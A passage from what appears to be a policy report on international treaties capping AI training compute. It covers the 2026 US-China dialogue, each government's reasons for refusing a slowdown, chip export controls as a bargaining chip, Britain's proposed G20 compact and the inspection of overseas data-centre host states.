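| Scher and colleagues | Banned above 10^24 FLOP, monitored from 10^22 | The United States and China at first | Sanctions, chip controls, disruption of projects |
| If Anyone Builds It | The same, with a lower cap on post-training | A council of 15 states | No right to own large clusters, protective action |
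| Scholefield and colleagues | Allowed above a threshold if audits are satisfactory | National safety institutes | An order to pause |
| Belfield | Allowed under rules that tighten with compute | National regulators and an agency that checks them | No advanced chips |

None of the four offers a good response to a violation by the United States or China itself. Sanctions and chip controls work on weaker countries, but the two would have little to use against each other besides the threat to resume training or, in the extreme, to attack data centers. That threat may well be enough, since both would lose what they had gained from the agreement. But it works only if the other side discovers the violation before it produces a decisive advantage.

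### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI safety gained some ground at the last two meetings. In September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for the two countries to report incidents to each other. The dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the announcement (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it is unclear which incidents would count or what the two sides would tell each other.

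In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two governments.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a two-day summit of Pacific economies. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent saying afterwards that the leaders had also agreed never to launch a major military operation without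 human involvement. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, notes that neither government put this agreement in a written statement.

Nothing in these accounts limits compute. The dialogue covers testing and risks, the channel covers incidents, and the military understanding covers the use of AI rather than its development. The military understanding shows that the leaders can agree on things that neither government publishes. But a secret limit on compute is very unlikely, because thousands of people at AI companies would have to carry it out. Trump also told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The only limits on compute between the two countries are American export controls on China.

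These small steps could still help with a later agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests nine years before they signed SALT I. If American and Chinese experts learn to test models in similar ways, their governments will find it easier to agree on which ones are dangerous. A channel for incidents would also let one side ask about a suspicious data center before it assumed the worst. Neither step makes a limit on training much more likely unless both governments want one.

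#### Why the American government refuses

Trump's main objection to a slowdown is that the United States would lose its lead. Kratsios wrote in September that dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance", and Stan reports that the United States asked the G20 not to govern AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would mean losing the advantage over China (Qi 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). Bessent has argued that American developers must stay ahead because that is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

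This argument is strong against a slowdown by the United States alone, since the nearest Chinese developers are only about half a year behind, but it is much weaker against a slowdown that China joins and the United States can verify. Officials have mostly not addressed that possibility, perhaps because they doubt that China would comply. Trump himself isn't entirely consistent. According to CNA, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together.

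Some members of Congress would go much further. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA. Congress could limit American companies by law without waiting for China. But that would make it much harder to answer the usual objection that the United States would fall behind, and most members of both parties have been more interested in restricting China's access to chips than in limiting American companies.

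#### Why the Chinese government refuses

Amodei's first essay proposed a slowdown together with measures against China. He asked the American government to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines to make them, and to act against smuggling and the renting of chips abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese officials responded to the slowdown and these measures together. A foreign ministry spokesman accused the executives of fearmongering, and the state newspaper *China Daily* called their proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*.

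Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in *Rzeczpospolita*'s *Pekin nie chce hamować AI*, a Polish report that draws on the *Washington Post*, asks what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China's help with the safety of the most advanced systems while denying it the most advanced compute. A joint slowdown would make the chip controls more effective, because Chinese firms would have to stop training while still being unable to buy what they needed to catch up. From China's side, this is worse than the terms Japan accepted in 1922, because Japan got something in return.

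The Chinese government doesn't dismiss the danger itself. On 14 September, the day of the *China Daily* editorial, an official standards body warned in a new safety framework that AI was tending toward "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better ones, and that the technology might develop faster than people could control. Amodei had given the same reason for slowing down two days earlier. But some Chinese officials have other dangers in mind. Rzeczpospolita reports that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, was worried that hostile forces could use AI against China's political system, which a limit on training compute would do little to prevent.

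It is hard to tell whether China would refuse a slowdown on fair terms, because nobody with authority has offered one. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that several Chinese experts reject the idea of a slowdown and want development to continue alongside work on safety. Although the headline refers to "Chinese Leaders", they were speaking as experts and not for the government.

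#### Chips as part of the bargain

The most obvious fair deal would be for the United States to sell China more chips and for China to accept inspections and a cap on training. American officials would then know where more of China's chips were. Chinese firms would also have less reason to smuggle chips or rent them abroad, which would make the remaining hidden chips easier to find.

American policy is moving the other way. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese firms' access to chips in other countries, and China threatened countermeasures. Trump has suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. Chinese firms have ordered few of the H200s they can already buy under licence, which Bessent attributes to China's wish to build its own industry. If he is right, chips will become a weaker incentive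 every year. But for now Huawei can't meet even Chinese demand, so the offer would still have considerable value.

The bills that Congress wants to attach to the defence budget would make such an exchange harder, because a president cannot offer to lift a restriction in negotiations once Congress has written it into law. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that China would probably treat the bill on chipmaking equipment as a red line.

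### The British proposal and the host states

Some governments want a wider agreement. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact", to be the main aim of Britain's year as chair of the G20 in 2027. It would have four "guardrails":

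- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- the public can trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands

None of them limits compute. The second and third resemble voluntary commitments that six American companies have already made. Burnham's experts doubt that checking will be enough. Britain's AI Security Institute told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

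The G20 has 21 members, including the European Union and the African Union, so it contains 210 pairs of parties, while the United States and China form only one. It normally decides by consensus, which gives the United States a chance to block anything it dislikes. Burnham hopes for signatures in November 2027, and at the recent pace the record for compute at one site would more than triple by then. Britain may be more useful as a source of expertise. It has offered other countries its institute's help, and the institute is due to publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026.

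With so few frontier developers, a government can more easily contact them to ask how fast the frontier is moving. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a single Saturday and planned to speak to OpenAI's within days.

A limit on compute would also need the consent of countries that train no frontier models. At half speed, ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia, about 90,000 H100e, could in a little over six hours reach the 10^24 FLOP that MIRI's drafts forbid, and only Malaysian officials could enter the building to check. The If Anyone Builds It draft would give each state 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100e into declared sites. Those sites might have to be within 12 hours' travel of an international airport so that inspectors could reach them.

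A host state that refused inspectors could benefit by attracting customers who wanted to avoid them. But almost all its chips would come from companies that American rules cover, so it would soon have no new ones to rent out. The American licensing rule for Malaysia and four other host states gives officials a ready way to apply this pressure. The pressure would be much more effective if China supported it. As long as the two governments disagree, a host state that offends one can look to the other for protection.

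Taiwan is harder to include in an agreement. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced AI chips there, so inspectors would want to record them as they leave its factories. But China claims Taiwan as its territory and would refuse to sign a treaty alongside it as an equal. The IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear reactors under an arrangement that involves the United States, although Taiwan isn't an IAEA member. A similar arrangement might work for chips.

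An agreement between two governments would also depend on the cooperation of eight others: the five host states, Taiwan, the Netherlands (for ASML's machines) and South Korea (for memory). Not all eight would need a say in the limit itself, but each would need to let inspectors in, share its records and refuse customers who offered to pay more for secrecy.
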